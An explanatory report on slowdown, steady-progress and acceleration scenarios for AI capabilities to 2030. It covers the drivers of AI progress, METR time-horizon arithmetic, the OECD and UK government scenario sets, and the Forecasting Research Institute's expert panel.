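# Scenarios of slowdown and acceleration in AI progress, and how lab leaders present them

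## What it means for AI progress to slow, continue or speed up

AI progress usually means improvement in what the most capable AI systems, called frontier models, can do. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build these systems. Each generation so far has been better than the last at writing software, doing mathematics and working through long tasks on a computer. How far and how fast they will improve matters to governments and investors as much as to the companies, but nobody can predict it with much confidence, so many of them plan around a few scenarios. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the OECD, uses four, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* sorts five scenarios into three groups, in which progress has slowed, continued or taken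 off.

The terms "slow", "continue" and "speed up" are ambiguous. AI progress can slow on one measure and hold steady on another, and a company may slow down because it cannot get enough chips or because it has decided to.

### What drives progress

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. In the first phase of training, computers adjust those numbers until the model is good at predicting the next fragment of text in a huge collection of writing. The amount of calculation this takes is called training compute. Increasing compute, data and model size together is called scaling, and it reduces prediction error in a regular way. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, count these regularities among the informative inputs for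 forecasting. Roughly, if a tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by some proportion, cutting it by the same proportion again takes another tenfold increase, so steady progress through scaling alone requires exponentially growing budgets.

Scaling also requires data, and people have written only so much text. Developers increasingly have AI systems generate some of the training material.

Algorithmic efficiency improves when better methods get more out of the same hardware. In an example from *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), efficiency has doubled if reaching a fixed score on a benchmark (a standard test for AI models) takes half as much compute this year as last. These gains multiply with growth in compute, so a developer that quadruples its compute and doubles its efficiency effectively has eight times as much compute.

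Reinforcement learning follows the first phase. The model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Developers use it to teach models to reason at length before they answer. It works best where a computer can check the result. Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but developers find it harder to use for work such as deciding what to research next, where people can't say exactly what counts as a good result or must wait a long time to see one.

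Developers can also use more compute while the model is answering. A model that writes out a longer chain of reasoning, or tries a problem many times and keeps the best attempt, often does better than the same model answering quickly. This extra compute is needed for every answer, whereas training is done once. Because a model's score depends on how much compute it uses to answer, a higher score may not mean a better model.

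These drivers can partly substitute for one another. If larger training runs began to produce smaller gains than expected, better methods or more reinforcement learning might make up the difference, so a problem with one driver does not necessarily mean that progress as a whole will slow.

### The shape of the curve

Judging whether AI progress is slowing requires a measure of progress, and a common one is the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, defines it as the time a human expert would need for tasks that a model is predicted to complete at a stated rate, usually half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes two-hour tasks several times faster than a person would.

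Growth is exponential when a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal period, and its speed is usually expressed as a doubling time. Suppose a model has a time horizon of one hour, and the horizon has lately doubled every seven months. METR's first published estimate for 2019 to 2025 was seven months, although its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time at a little over four months for the years since 2023. How long would the time horizon be in three years if the doubling time stayed at seven months, lengthened to nine or shrank to five?

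| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Time horizon after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 2.5 times | 16 hours |
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 35 hours |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 147 hours |

The seven-month row shows steady progress at the recent rate. The nine-month row shows a slowdown, in which capabilities keep improving but at a lower rate. Progress would still hardly feel slow to a person using the models, since the horizon grows from one hour to two working days. The five-month row shows an acceleration, because the rate of improvement has risen.

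The three scenarios are hard to tell apart at first. After six months their horizons would be 1.6, 1.8 and 2.3 hours, and measurement error is much larger than those differences. Using its enlarged set of tasks, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, at between just under three hours and just over twelve. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, but a single release is not enough to tell which scenario is happening.

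A one-time drop in doubling time from seven months to five leaves growth exponential. Growth is faster than exponential when each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 70 months (7 divided by 0.1). No physical quantity can follow that curve to the end, though it might describe a few years well. A researcher at METR (2026) points out that the time horizon is unusual because an AI that could do any task a person can, however long, would have an infinite horizon. Growth in this measure should therefore eventually be faster than exponential.

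The opposite possibility is an S-curve, on which growth at first looks exponential, then slows and levels out below a ceiling. In the simplest version, the logistic curve, the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling reached, so it is 90% of its original value at a tenth of the ceiling and 50% at half. A stall is the flat part at the top, where the best systems stop improving while people keep finding uses for the ones they have. METR does not fit a logistic curve to its data, because it has seen no sign of growth slowing and because the early part of a logistic curve looks so much like an exponential that tiny differences in the data would imply very different ceilings. Years of steady growth are therefore weak evidence against a later stall. Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* that its exponential trends may turn out to be S-curves,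 though it has not yet seen one bend.

Whether progress appears to accelerate also depends on how it is measured. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, publishes a capability index that combines a model's results on 41 benchmarks into a single score. If models gain the same number of points every year, their progress is a straight line on the index, but it could be exponential when measured in hours of time horizon. Both descriptions can be accurate. Equal multiples of time horizon can also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that the tenfold step from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the tenfold step from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A claim of acceleration is therefore definite only when it comes with a measure and an earlier period for comparison.

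### When AI does the research

The main reason to expect acceleration is that AI systems are taking over some of the work of building AI. Chan and colleagues divide that work into finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Research automation means AI doing some or all of this work, from suggesting a hypothesis to running the whole process with teams of artificial researchers.

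Recursive self-improvement is the most extreme form of acceleration. Anthropic uses the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and wrote in its essay that it had not reached that point. Some speakers use the term far more loosely, for any AI that helps build the next one, which is already happening. A statement that a company "has" recursive self-improvement can therefore describe either a major advance or routine practice, depending on the definition.

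Uplift, a more modest notion, is how much faster people work with AI than without it. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees across its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much output with the company's newest model as with no AI. Anthropic suspects the true figure was somewhat lower. Even if the estimate were accurate, it would not show that the company was making progress four times as fast.

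The reason is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering: the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80 of those days' work ten times faster. That work now takes 8 days. The other 20 days are unchanged, so the project takes 28 days and the whole goes about 3.6 times faster, not ten. In general, if AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the overall speed-up is

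1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

With *p* at 80%, even infinitely fast AI would leave the 20 days of work it can't do, so the gain can never exceed five times. If AI could instead do 95% of the work at the same tenfold speed, the project would take 14.5 days, a gain of 6.9 times. Past a certain point, the share of the work that AI can do matters more than how quickly it does it, because the remaining work becomes the bottleneck. At Anthropic, code review has been one such bottleneck, as people struggle to read changes as fast as AI produces them.

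The formula assumes that the mix of work stays the same, but it often changes. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, observes that if everything other than coding were a strict bottleneck, faster coding could raise code output only up to a limit. An engineer who used to spend half the day coding could then at most double their output. An eightfold rise suggests that the other work sped up too, or that engineers are now producing a lot of code nobody would have bothered to write before. Anthropic says the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

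A fixed uplift raises the rate of progress only once. Progress keeps accelerating only if better AI continues to speed up research faster than new improvements become harder to find, which some forecasters model with a feedback equation. Experiments also need compute, and making researchers faster does not by itself create more of it.

### Scenarios, forecasts and targets

A scenario describes a possible future, and its writer need not think it likely. The UK government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report HTML (Annex C)* states that scenarios "are not predictions". Policymakers can use them to check whether a plan would hold up under different conditions. A forecast gives the probability of an event, such as a 30% chance that it happens before a given date. People can score forecasts afterwards, but they need many forecasts to do so fairly, because events with a 10% chance sometimes happen. A target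 is what a company intends to do.

Public statements often mix forecasts, targets and scenarios. Chan and colleagues report that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028. This is partly a target as well as a forecast, because Altman runs the company that would build the system. If OpenAI misses the date, the reason might be a change of plan or a shortage of money more than any limit of the technology. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments use even forecasts mainly as material for scenarios, much as defence planners prepare for contingencies without first agreeing on how probable they are.

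"Slowdown" also has two meanings. Progress can slow because returns to scaling diminish, chips and electricity run short, or investors stop paying. A slowdown can also be deliberate, when companies or governments choose it, for instance to give safety research time to catch up. Lists of possible causes tend to mix the two. Sarma and colleagues, discussing what could bring on another "AI winter" (a period in which research advances dry up), listed technical plateaus and tight credit alongside public backlash and regulation. The curve on a graph might bend in the same way in every case, but developers who have chosen to hold back could resume, while those who have hit a limit must first find a way round it.

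A slowdown in capabilities is also different from a slowdown in the spread of AI through the economy. Firms take years to reorganise around a new technology, so offices and factories could change rapidly even while frontier capabilities stall. Capabilities can also advance long before businesses make full use of them. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work, was 2116. The survey is old for this field, and answers to such surveys shift by ten to fifteen years with the wording of the question, but wording alone would not easily explain a 69-year difference.

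### Four kinds of indicator

There are four kinds of evidence about whether AI progress is slowing, continuing or speeding up. *Inputs* are the training compute, data, chips, electricity and money that developers use. They tend to change first, because a company has to order chips and build data centres well before it can train a model on them. However, they measure effort, which can grow even when results disappoint.

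*Capabilities* are what the models can do, as measured by benchmarks, capability indices and time horizons. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models score close to the maximum. Scores then flatten whether or not the models are still improving. Evaluators respond with harder tests, as METR did in November 2026 when it added tasks that take people far longer, but a new set of tasks can itself change the measured trend.

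*Speed of research* covers uplift, the share of research work that AI does, and the rate at which algorithmic efficiency improves. These measures bear most directly on acceleration. Time horizon is a poor substitute, because doubling it does not double the amount of work AI can take over. The remaining failures may be more complicated and each need more human labour. The companies hold the best data. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to internal records and then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can check only part of the reasoning behind this estimate.

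*Effects in the world* include revenue, adoption, jobs and productivity. They show whether AI is useful, but they lag behind capabilities and depend on many other things. For example, the combined revenue of several companies can accelerate even if no single company's does, because the faster-growing companies come to make up more of the total. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in the first part of 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. At those rates, their combined revenue grows a little under sevenfold a year when their shares are equal, and more than eightfold when Anthropic has three quarters of it.

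The indicators are more useful in combination. If capabilities flatten while inputs keep climbing, the likely explanation is diminishing returns, provided the tests have not saturated. If both flatten, the cause could be a shortage of inputs or a decision to slow down, and telling which requires looking at what companies and governments were trying to do. If research speeds up but capability growth does not rise to match, that suggests a bottleneck or improvements that are getting harder to find.

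## The OECD and UK government scenarios for 2030

In February 2026 the OECD, which advises its mostly wealthy member countries on economic policy, published four scenarios for AI in 2030. The UK government followed in June with five of its own. Neither set includes probabilities. The main difference is that the OECD's scenarios include a complete halt in progress, while the UK's do not.

Hobbs and colleagues wrote the OECD scenarios as a working paper, which does not represent the organisation's official view. They drew on published research, trend extrapolation and interviews with nine specialists in computer science and robotics. Their evidence on capabilities ends in October 2025, so some of the scenarios have quickly become dated.

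### Four levels of capability

In the stall scenario, the best systems of mid-2030 closely resemble those of 2025. Companies have made them easier to use and built them into more products. They can quickly do some tasks that take a person hours, but they still make up facts, lose track of what they are doing in longer tasks, and need detailed prompting and checking.

In the slowdown scenario, AI is a useful assistant for anything done on a computer. It completes well-defined tasks that would take a person hours or days, and it reasons at a researcher's level in structured fields such as mathematics. People still have to define the tasks and review important decisions. AI struggles to learn new skills after deployment, and robots mostly stay in laboratories and warehouses.

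In the steady progress scenario, AI systems carry out many professional tasks that take about a month, provided the work is entirely digital. People set the direction and the limits. The systems learn on the job to some extent, through databases of key facts, regular retraining and very large context windows (the amount of text a model can consider at once).

In the acceleration scenario, AI matches or surpasses people at most or all cognitive work. It pursues broad goals, revises them when circumstances change and learns continuously. Robots still lag behind people in most physical jobs, except those they were built for.

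The scenarios describe a single year, 2030, and the same path could look different a little earlier or later. Hobbs and colleagues point out that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau. Some of their interviewees expected fairly slow progress to 2030 but still thought AI would reach the accelerated level in a later decade.

To make the levels comparable, the paper scores each scenario on the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, nine scales on which 5 is roughly human level. AI researchers and psychologists developed the scales, which the OECD still labels beta. The scores for 2030 are hypothetical.

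| Indicator | Late 2024, and stall in 2030 | Slowdown | Steady progress | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
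| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Metacognition here means a system's ability to monitor its own reasoning, recognize the limits of its knowledge and pick out relevant information. It largely determines how long an AI system can work alone before it strays from its task, so the step from 3 to 4 on that row accounts for much of the difference between an assistant and a system that can run a project.

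The scales are coarse, and in the slowdown scenario five of the nine abilities improve by less than a full level, so their scores don't change. The starting scores are also old. They describe systems of late 2024, although the paper labels the changes "from 2025". AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad during 2025, so the starting score of 2 for problem solving may already have been too low when the scenarios began.

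The indicators are more informative in the paper's eight variants, where abilities improve unevenly. In Forgetful AI, a variant of the steady progress scenario, scores for metacognition, creativity and vision all reach 4, but developers never solve the problem of memory, which stays at 3. This holds problem solving at 3 and social interaction at 2, since both depend on remembering context. The most extreme variant is superintelligence, with scores above 5 on every cognitive scale.

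### Reasons for each path

Progress by 2030 depends heavily on whether models keep improving as developers train them with more compute. Each numbered generation of OpenAI's GPT models used about a hundred times as much training compute as the one before, and the cost of the compute for frontier models rose 2.8 times a year from 2015 to 2024. Investors will pay for that growth only as long as the results justify it, and Hobbs and colleagues saw some signs that larger models were already improving less than developers had hoped. But they also cite estimates that a training run with 10,000 times GPT-4's compute should be possible by 2030. The five US companies that spend most were on course to invest $736 billion in 2025 and 2026. This shows that the companies expect a return, but some of the data centres they are building will be used only to serve customers, not to train new models.

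Reinforcement learning raises a similar question. If the reasoning that models learn from mathematics and coding carries over to other work, progress could continue at its recent rate. If it doesn't, models may remain narrow tools. The growth of reinforcement learning is also limited by total training compute. The compute that developers spend on training models to reason had been growing about tenfold a year, while their total training compute grows about fourfold. At those rates, the share spent on reasoning grows about 2.5 times a year, so a share of 10% would fill the whole budget in two and a half years. The paper cites an estimate that developers would reach this limit in 2026, after which compute for reasoning could grow only as fast as total training compute.

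Better algorithms could make up for some of this. Between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. More than a tenth of that gain came from the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Five years is long enough for another invention of similar importance. But researchers may have already found the easiest improvements. Some analysts also argue that the most important recent improvements bring substantial benefits only at large scale. If they are right, a shortage of compute would slow algorithmic progress too, and the drivers of AI progress would be less able to substitute for one another than they appear.

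The case for acceleration rests on AI speeding up its own development. Hobbs and colleagues had mixed evidence on this. In randomised trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, developers completed tasks at a 26% higher rate with coding assistants. A separate trial found a 30% improvement in completion time. In another, experienced developers working in their area of expertise were about 20% slower with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. All these trials predate the coding agents of 2026 and are a poor guide to their effects. The paper's other objections, that experiments could run short of compute or energy and that ideas get harder to find, are less dated.

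Each scenario has a historical analogue. Passenger aircraft got much faster between 1930 and 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. Antibiotic discovery slowed after the 1960s, once researchers had made the easy finds. Computer chips kept doubling in power for five decades, and the cost of DNA sequencing fell faster than exponentially from 2000 to 2020. All four curves therefore occur in real technologies, but the analogues don't help much in choosing between the scenarios. Aircraft ran into steeply rising drag near the speed of sound. The closest thing to a physical barrier that the paper identifies for AI is the supply of electricity, which it projects will begin to limit growth around 2030.

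The paper does not distinguish between deliberate and unintended slowdowns. The possible causes it lists for both the stall and the slowdown include technical limits, falling investment, public caution and policy that holds back development, deliberately or not.

### The arithmetic of the four curves

In an annex, Hobbs and colleagues turn the scenarios into curves of time horizon, based on METR's measurements of software tasks. Their starting point is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 and which could complete 26-minute tasks with 80% success. The rules are simple:

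- In the stall, the horizon doubles once more and then stays there.
- In the slowdown, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before.
- In steady progress, every doubling takes seven months.
- In the acceleration, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

Let the first doubling take *T* months and each later one take *q* times as long as its predecessor. The first *n* doublings then take

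*T* + *Tq* + *Tq*² + … + *Tq*ⁿ⁻¹ = *T*(1 − *q*ⁿ)/(1 − *q*) months.

There are about 58 months between August 2025 and mid-2030. For the slowdown, with *T* = 7 and *q* = 1.3, 1.3ⁿ = 1 + 58 × 0.3/7 ≈ 3.49, so *n* is about 4.8. The first four doublings take 7, 9.1, 11.8 and 15.4 months, and the fifth, which needs 20, is still under way in mid-2030. With steady progress, *q* is 1 and the doubling times add up to *nT*, so there are 58/7, or about 8.3, doublings. The acceleration, with *q* = 0.9, gives 16.7 doublings, and by the end each takes less than six weeks.

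The task lengths below are calculated from these assumptions and are not from the paper. The last column starts from GPT-5's time horizon at 50% success, taken as 137 minutes.

| Scenario | Doublings by mid-2030 | Horizon at 80% success | Horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | 1 | 52 minutes | 4.6 hours |
| Slowdown | 4.8 | 12 hours | 62 hours |
| Steady progress | 8.3 | 135 hours | 710 hours |
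| Acceleration | 16.7 | 47,000 hours | 250,000 hours |

At an 80% success rate, AI can do tasks that take a day and a half of office work in the slowdown scenario, and more than three weeks in the steady-progress scenario. The acceleration scenario gives more than twenty years of full-time work, a length at which the horizon is no longer a useful measure. Hobbs and colleagues therefore cut their curves off at one month, which the accelerated curve reaches in mid-2029.

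The scenarios use a month of 43,830 minutes, which includes nights and weekends. In the steady progress scenario, AI can complete, half the time, software tasks that are 24 days long. METR measures task length in human working time, so 24 days means 576 hours of work. A person working eight hours a day would need 72 working days, or more than three months, so the scenario involves much longer tasks than "24 days" suggests.

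The annex also gives two starting values for GPT-5's horizon at 50% success, 137 minutes in a table and 217 minutes in the text. The second is probably a slip, because 137 minutes is 2 hours 17 minutes. The published results also fit the lower number, since doubling 137 minutes gives a little over four and a half hours and the paper gives 4 hours for the stall, whereas doubling 217 would give more than seven. The figure of 24 days is eight doublings from 137 minutes, slightly fewer than the 8.3 in the table above, as if the count began in October 2025. The choice of baseline shifts the steady curve by less than five months, so it matters much less than the assumed doubling times.

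The paper applies the same rules to six other kinds of task, and the scenarios end up further apart where AI had been improving faster. The horizon for autonomous driving had been doubling only every 20 months. In 2030 it is 3 hours in the stall, 10 hours in the slowdown and a day in both of the faster scenarios. The horizon for computer use, which means operating ordinary software to reach a goal, started at 1.8 minutes but had been doubling every four months, one of the steepest trends. It has the widest gap between scenarios, with 3 minutes in the stall, 3 hours in the slowdown and more than a month in steady progress. METR had less data for these six kinds of task than for software.

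### How much the acceleration depends on one number

Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% speed-up "relatively arbitrary" and test two others. If each doubling took 30% less time than the last, the accelerated outcome would arrive in 2027. If each took 3% less, it would arrive in 2034. With no speed-up, it would arrive in 2037.

If the outcome is set at the 16.7 doublings of mid-2030, the formula gives 2027, 2033 and 2035, which does not quite match these dates. The published dates fit a higher threshold of about 20 doublings, which the 10% curve reaches in September 2030. Raising the threshold by about three doublings delays the date under steady progress by almost two years, but the date on the 10% curve by only three and a half months. With a 30% speed-up, the threshold hardly affects the date, because all later doublings together fit within 7/0.3, or about 23 months, and the curve reaches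 infinity in July 2027.

A modest difference in the assumed speed-up thus moves the same outcome by as much as ten years. The annex is useful for showing what each assumption implies, but the paper contains no measurement that would favour 3% over 30%.

The stall scenario can already be checked. It capped the time horizon at about four and a half hours at 50% success, a level the paper projected AI would reach within six months if the trend held. The paper came out in February 2026, six months after GPT-5. The UK government, citing METR, puts the horizon for that month at about 12 hours. That is well above both the stall's ceiling and the accelerated curve, which was at about four hours in February and would not reach 12 until late 2026.

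A single estimate from METR does not establish an acceleration, since its error bars are wide and METR had changed its set of tasks. But the stall scenario would fit only if the true time horizon were less than two fifths of the estimate. That scenario, in which the systems of 2030 are much like those of 2025, was out of date at about the time it was published, though progress could still plateau at a higher level.

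### The UK's three trajectories

The UK government built its scenarios from six "critical uncertainties", which are very important factors whose outcomes are uncertain. Each has a scale from 1 to 5 that covers the plausible range for 2030. Even a 1 for capability means systems substantially better than those of 2026. A high score is not necessarily good, since a 5 for labour displacement means that AI is mainly replacing workers.

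| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The capability scores correspond to three trajectories. In the first, progress slows, and AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. It beats experts in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as software engineering, and writes nearly all code, but it remains weak at open-ended work and original insight. In the second, progress continues, and AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks and can do most of what a remote worker does, including projects of a month or longer. In the third, progress takes off,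 and AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The upper two trajectories differ in whether research automation meets a bottleneck. In both, AI does a large share of AI research. In the lower of the two, progress continues, but shortages of compute and good data produce diminishing returns. In the take-off, automated research sets off rapid recursive self-improvement, helped by further scaling and better algorithms. The government's evidence does not settle which is more likely. The government notes that fully automating the research would probably require AI to produce original ideas and master tasks where success is hard to verify.

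Each of the lower trajectories has two scenarios, which differ on the other uncertainties. In Slow Burn, businesses give AI limited access and autonomy, adoption spreads at about the pace of electrification in the early twentieth century, and job losses stay within certain roles and sectors. Open Frontier has equally capable AI, but models that anyone can download nearly catch up with the proprietary ones. Cheap AI spreads among legitimate firms and criminal groups at about the pace of the early internet, and the most exposed sectors lay off many staff. Augmented Growth has better AI than Open Frontier but less displacement, because people stay involved in most tasks and many new jobs appear. In Transformation Economy, firms automate most remote work from 2029, and only half of the people they replace find new jobs.

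Progress slows after 2028 in both Slow Burn and Open Frontier. In Slow Burn, compute runs short, current model designs reach their limits, and developers cannot get enough good data for many kinds of specialised work. In Open Frontier, geopolitical conflict disrupts supply chains and makes compute scarce. Both scenarios also include a market correction in 2028. In Open Frontier, it begins when customers move to cheaper downloadable models and the value of the leading developers falls. Neither slowdown is deliberate, as companies and governments other than the UK's do not agree to hold back in either scenario. The scenarios leave out any action by the UK government so that officials can test policies against them.

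A slowdown that starts only after 2028 would probably leave software agents more capable than Slow Burn describes. If the 12-hour horizon of February 2026 kept doubling every seven months until the end of 2028, it would reach about 350 hours, or two months of full-time work. Yet on the slow trajectory, AI completes tasks in software and similar fields that would take an expert "days". The government warns that its scenarios are not a simple extrapolation of METR's data, which cover tidy, checkable tasks at 50% reliability, and "days" may refer to work that AI does more reliably.

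### How far the slow case has moved

The UK scenarios replace a set that officials wrote in 2023 for that year's international AI safety summit. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) used five uncertainties instead of six, because it treated job losses as part of adoption. Two extremes for each uncertainty give 32 combinations. The team discarded the incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

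The slow scenario in that set is AI Disappoints. In this scenario, AI in 2030 writes better text than it did in 2023 but still makes factual mistakes. It struggles with complex reasoning and other multi-step tasks, and usually needs close human oversight. Partly autonomous agents exist, but only organisations that have overcome the practical barriers use them. A shortage of good data has slowed development, and disappointed investors have moved on to fusion energy and quantum computing.

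Slow Burn, its successor, has the same capability score of 1 but describes a very different future. In Slow Burn, many office workers spend the day managing several AI agents, which plan work, delegate it and check one another's results. According to the UK government, AI in 2026 already operated with high autonomy and surpassed experts in certain domains. The earlier scenario's disappointing 2030 was therefore already too pessimistic about capabilities by 2026.

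Part of the new slow case resembles the old fast one. In Advanced AI on a Knife Edge, the 2023 scenario with the most capable general system, the Government Office for Science imagined an AI that could work on one task for several days or weeks. By 2026, the slow case included tasks that would take an expert days. Expectations have clearly risen, although the first figure measures the AI's working time and the second a person's, and the 2023 system was good at almost any task, not just checkable ones.

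A capability score of 1 now stands for much better AI than before, so scores from the two editions are not directly comparable. Some scores also changed because the authors revised the scenarios. Open Frontier is a revised version of a 2023 scenario called AI "Wild West", which had a capability score of 3. They lowered the score to 1 to make the scenario one of slowing rather than continued progress. They also lowered Slow Burn's adoption score from 2 to 1 because the scenario now represents the lowest adoption they consider plausible by 2030.

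A rising floor does not by itself suggest that progress will continue, because the lowest plausible level for 2030 goes up whenever AI improves, even in the last year before a plateau. But the two failures do show a weakness in defining a slow scenario by its end point. Both AI Disappoints and the OECD's stall tied slow progress to capabilities close to those of the time of writing, which a year or two of ordinary progress could overtake. The size of the gains from one year to the next would have been a more durable test.

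### What scenarios without odds are good for

Hobbs and colleagues do not assign probabilities to the scenarios because the uncertainties are too great for an accurate forecast, and their interviewees had little confidence in their own predictions. For 2030, the experts expected capabilities in line with the slowdown and steady progress scenarios. All of them thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible. Some included a halt or superintelligence in that range, while others doubted that AI would match people even within decades. Their answers amount to a rough forecast centred on the middle two scenarios, but they come from only nine people.

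The UK government has a more principled reason for not giving probabilities. It distinguishes risk, where people can calculate odds, from deep uncertainty, where even the range of outcomes is unknown and more data will not settle the matter. Its scenarios also overlap, and the real future could move from one to another, so they are not separate alternatives whose probabilities would add up to 100%. Each scenario specifies outcomes on six scales, which makes it almost certain to be wrong in some detail. The three capability trajectories are much simpler, and these objections don't rule out giving probabilities for them. People routinely do so for comparable questions, though nobody should put much trust in the exact numbers.

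The scenarios have no probabilities attached, but this matters little for policies that would help in all of them. The Government Office for Science identified several of these in 2023, including teaching more people to use AI safely and building international cooperation. Officials can also test a policy against all five UK scenarios, asking who would lose out in each and what they would need to change. They might find that a plan for retraining office workers would work in Slow Burn but fail in Transformation Economy, which is useful to know however likely each scenario is.

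Expensive measures that pay off in only one scenario are harder to judge. Suppose a safeguard costs £1 billion and would prevent a £20 billion loss, but only in Take-Off. Considering money alone, it is worth buying if the chance of Take-Off is above 5%. Officials who have only the scenarios cannot tell whether it is, and they may treat all five as equally likely. That would be a mistake, because experts originally chose the set for its variety.

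The OECD and UK scenarios are not independent, so their agreement does not fill the gap. Hamish Hobbs, first author of the OECD paper, is among the outside experts who advised on or reviewed the UK report. The UK's AI Security Institute supplied one of the OECD's nine interviewees and a member of the UK project team. Hobbs and colleagues also contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the UK government cites as evidence.

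People who use scenarios still judge how likely they are. When England's health department adapted the UK set, it assumed advanced AI and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. Those three put the most strain on the health system, so the choice makes sense for a stress test. But it leaves out both scenarios in which progress slows, and a department that planned only for the other three could pay for AI that arrives late or never becomes reliable enough to use.

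## Expert panels on slow, moderate and rapid progress

Some groups outside government put odds on written scenarios. The largest such effort is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has surveyed the panel about once a month since June 2025. In the first results, experts gave on average 28% to slow progress by 2030 and 23% to rapid progress, leaving about half for moderate progress. The institute asked an unusual question, so these figures aren't straightforward probabilities, and they probably overstate how likely experts think rapid progress is.

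### The panel and its three scenarios

For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) recruited 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also has 1,400 members of the US public and 60 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events, mostly geopolitical ones.

The experts who responded may differ from those who did not. Of those who responded, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about advanced AI is common, compared with 14% of those invited. Staff of leading AI labs responded less often than others. The institute reweighted the answers to correct for this, and the results barely changed. Answers also varied little by profession. Of 408 comparisons between types of expert, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, compared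 with about 20 expected by chance alone.

The three scenarios are each about a page long. These are some of the things AI can do in them by the end of 2030:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Half of freelance jobs that take a person 8 hours | Almost all freelance jobs of up to 5 days | No human freelancer can do better |
| Science | Literature reviews and data analysis, but few solutions to hard problems | Rapid but incremental advances, with human assistants | Years of research in days, weeks or months |
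| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that publishers would accept with normal editing | Novels of Pulitzer Prize quality |
| Driving | No full autonomy | Robotaxis that go anywhere a human driver can | Robotaxis 99.9% safer than human drivers |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher slowly, with occasional help | Load it as well as most people, in any US home | Also fix the plumbing, in any home in the world |

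A capability counts if some AI system has it, works about as reliably as a professional and costs no more than the professional's salary for the same amount of time, even if few people use the system. Offices could therefore look much the same in the rapid scenario as in the slow one.

The slow-progress scenario is more a slowdown than a stall, although Murphy and colleagues describe it as a plateau close to current levels. GPT-5, the best model METR had tested when the first surveys closed, had a time horizon of a little over two hours. Doing half of all eight-hour jobs, as AI does in this scenario, would require a time horizon more than three times as long.

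### Scoring a question that has no answer

The institute pays prizes for accuracy, so it must judge which forecasts were right. It can look up the answers to most questions, but not whether progress was "rapid", so in December 2030 it will ask the panel which scenario best matches the level of AI capabilities. Today's panelists predict what percentage of their colleagues will choose each scenario.

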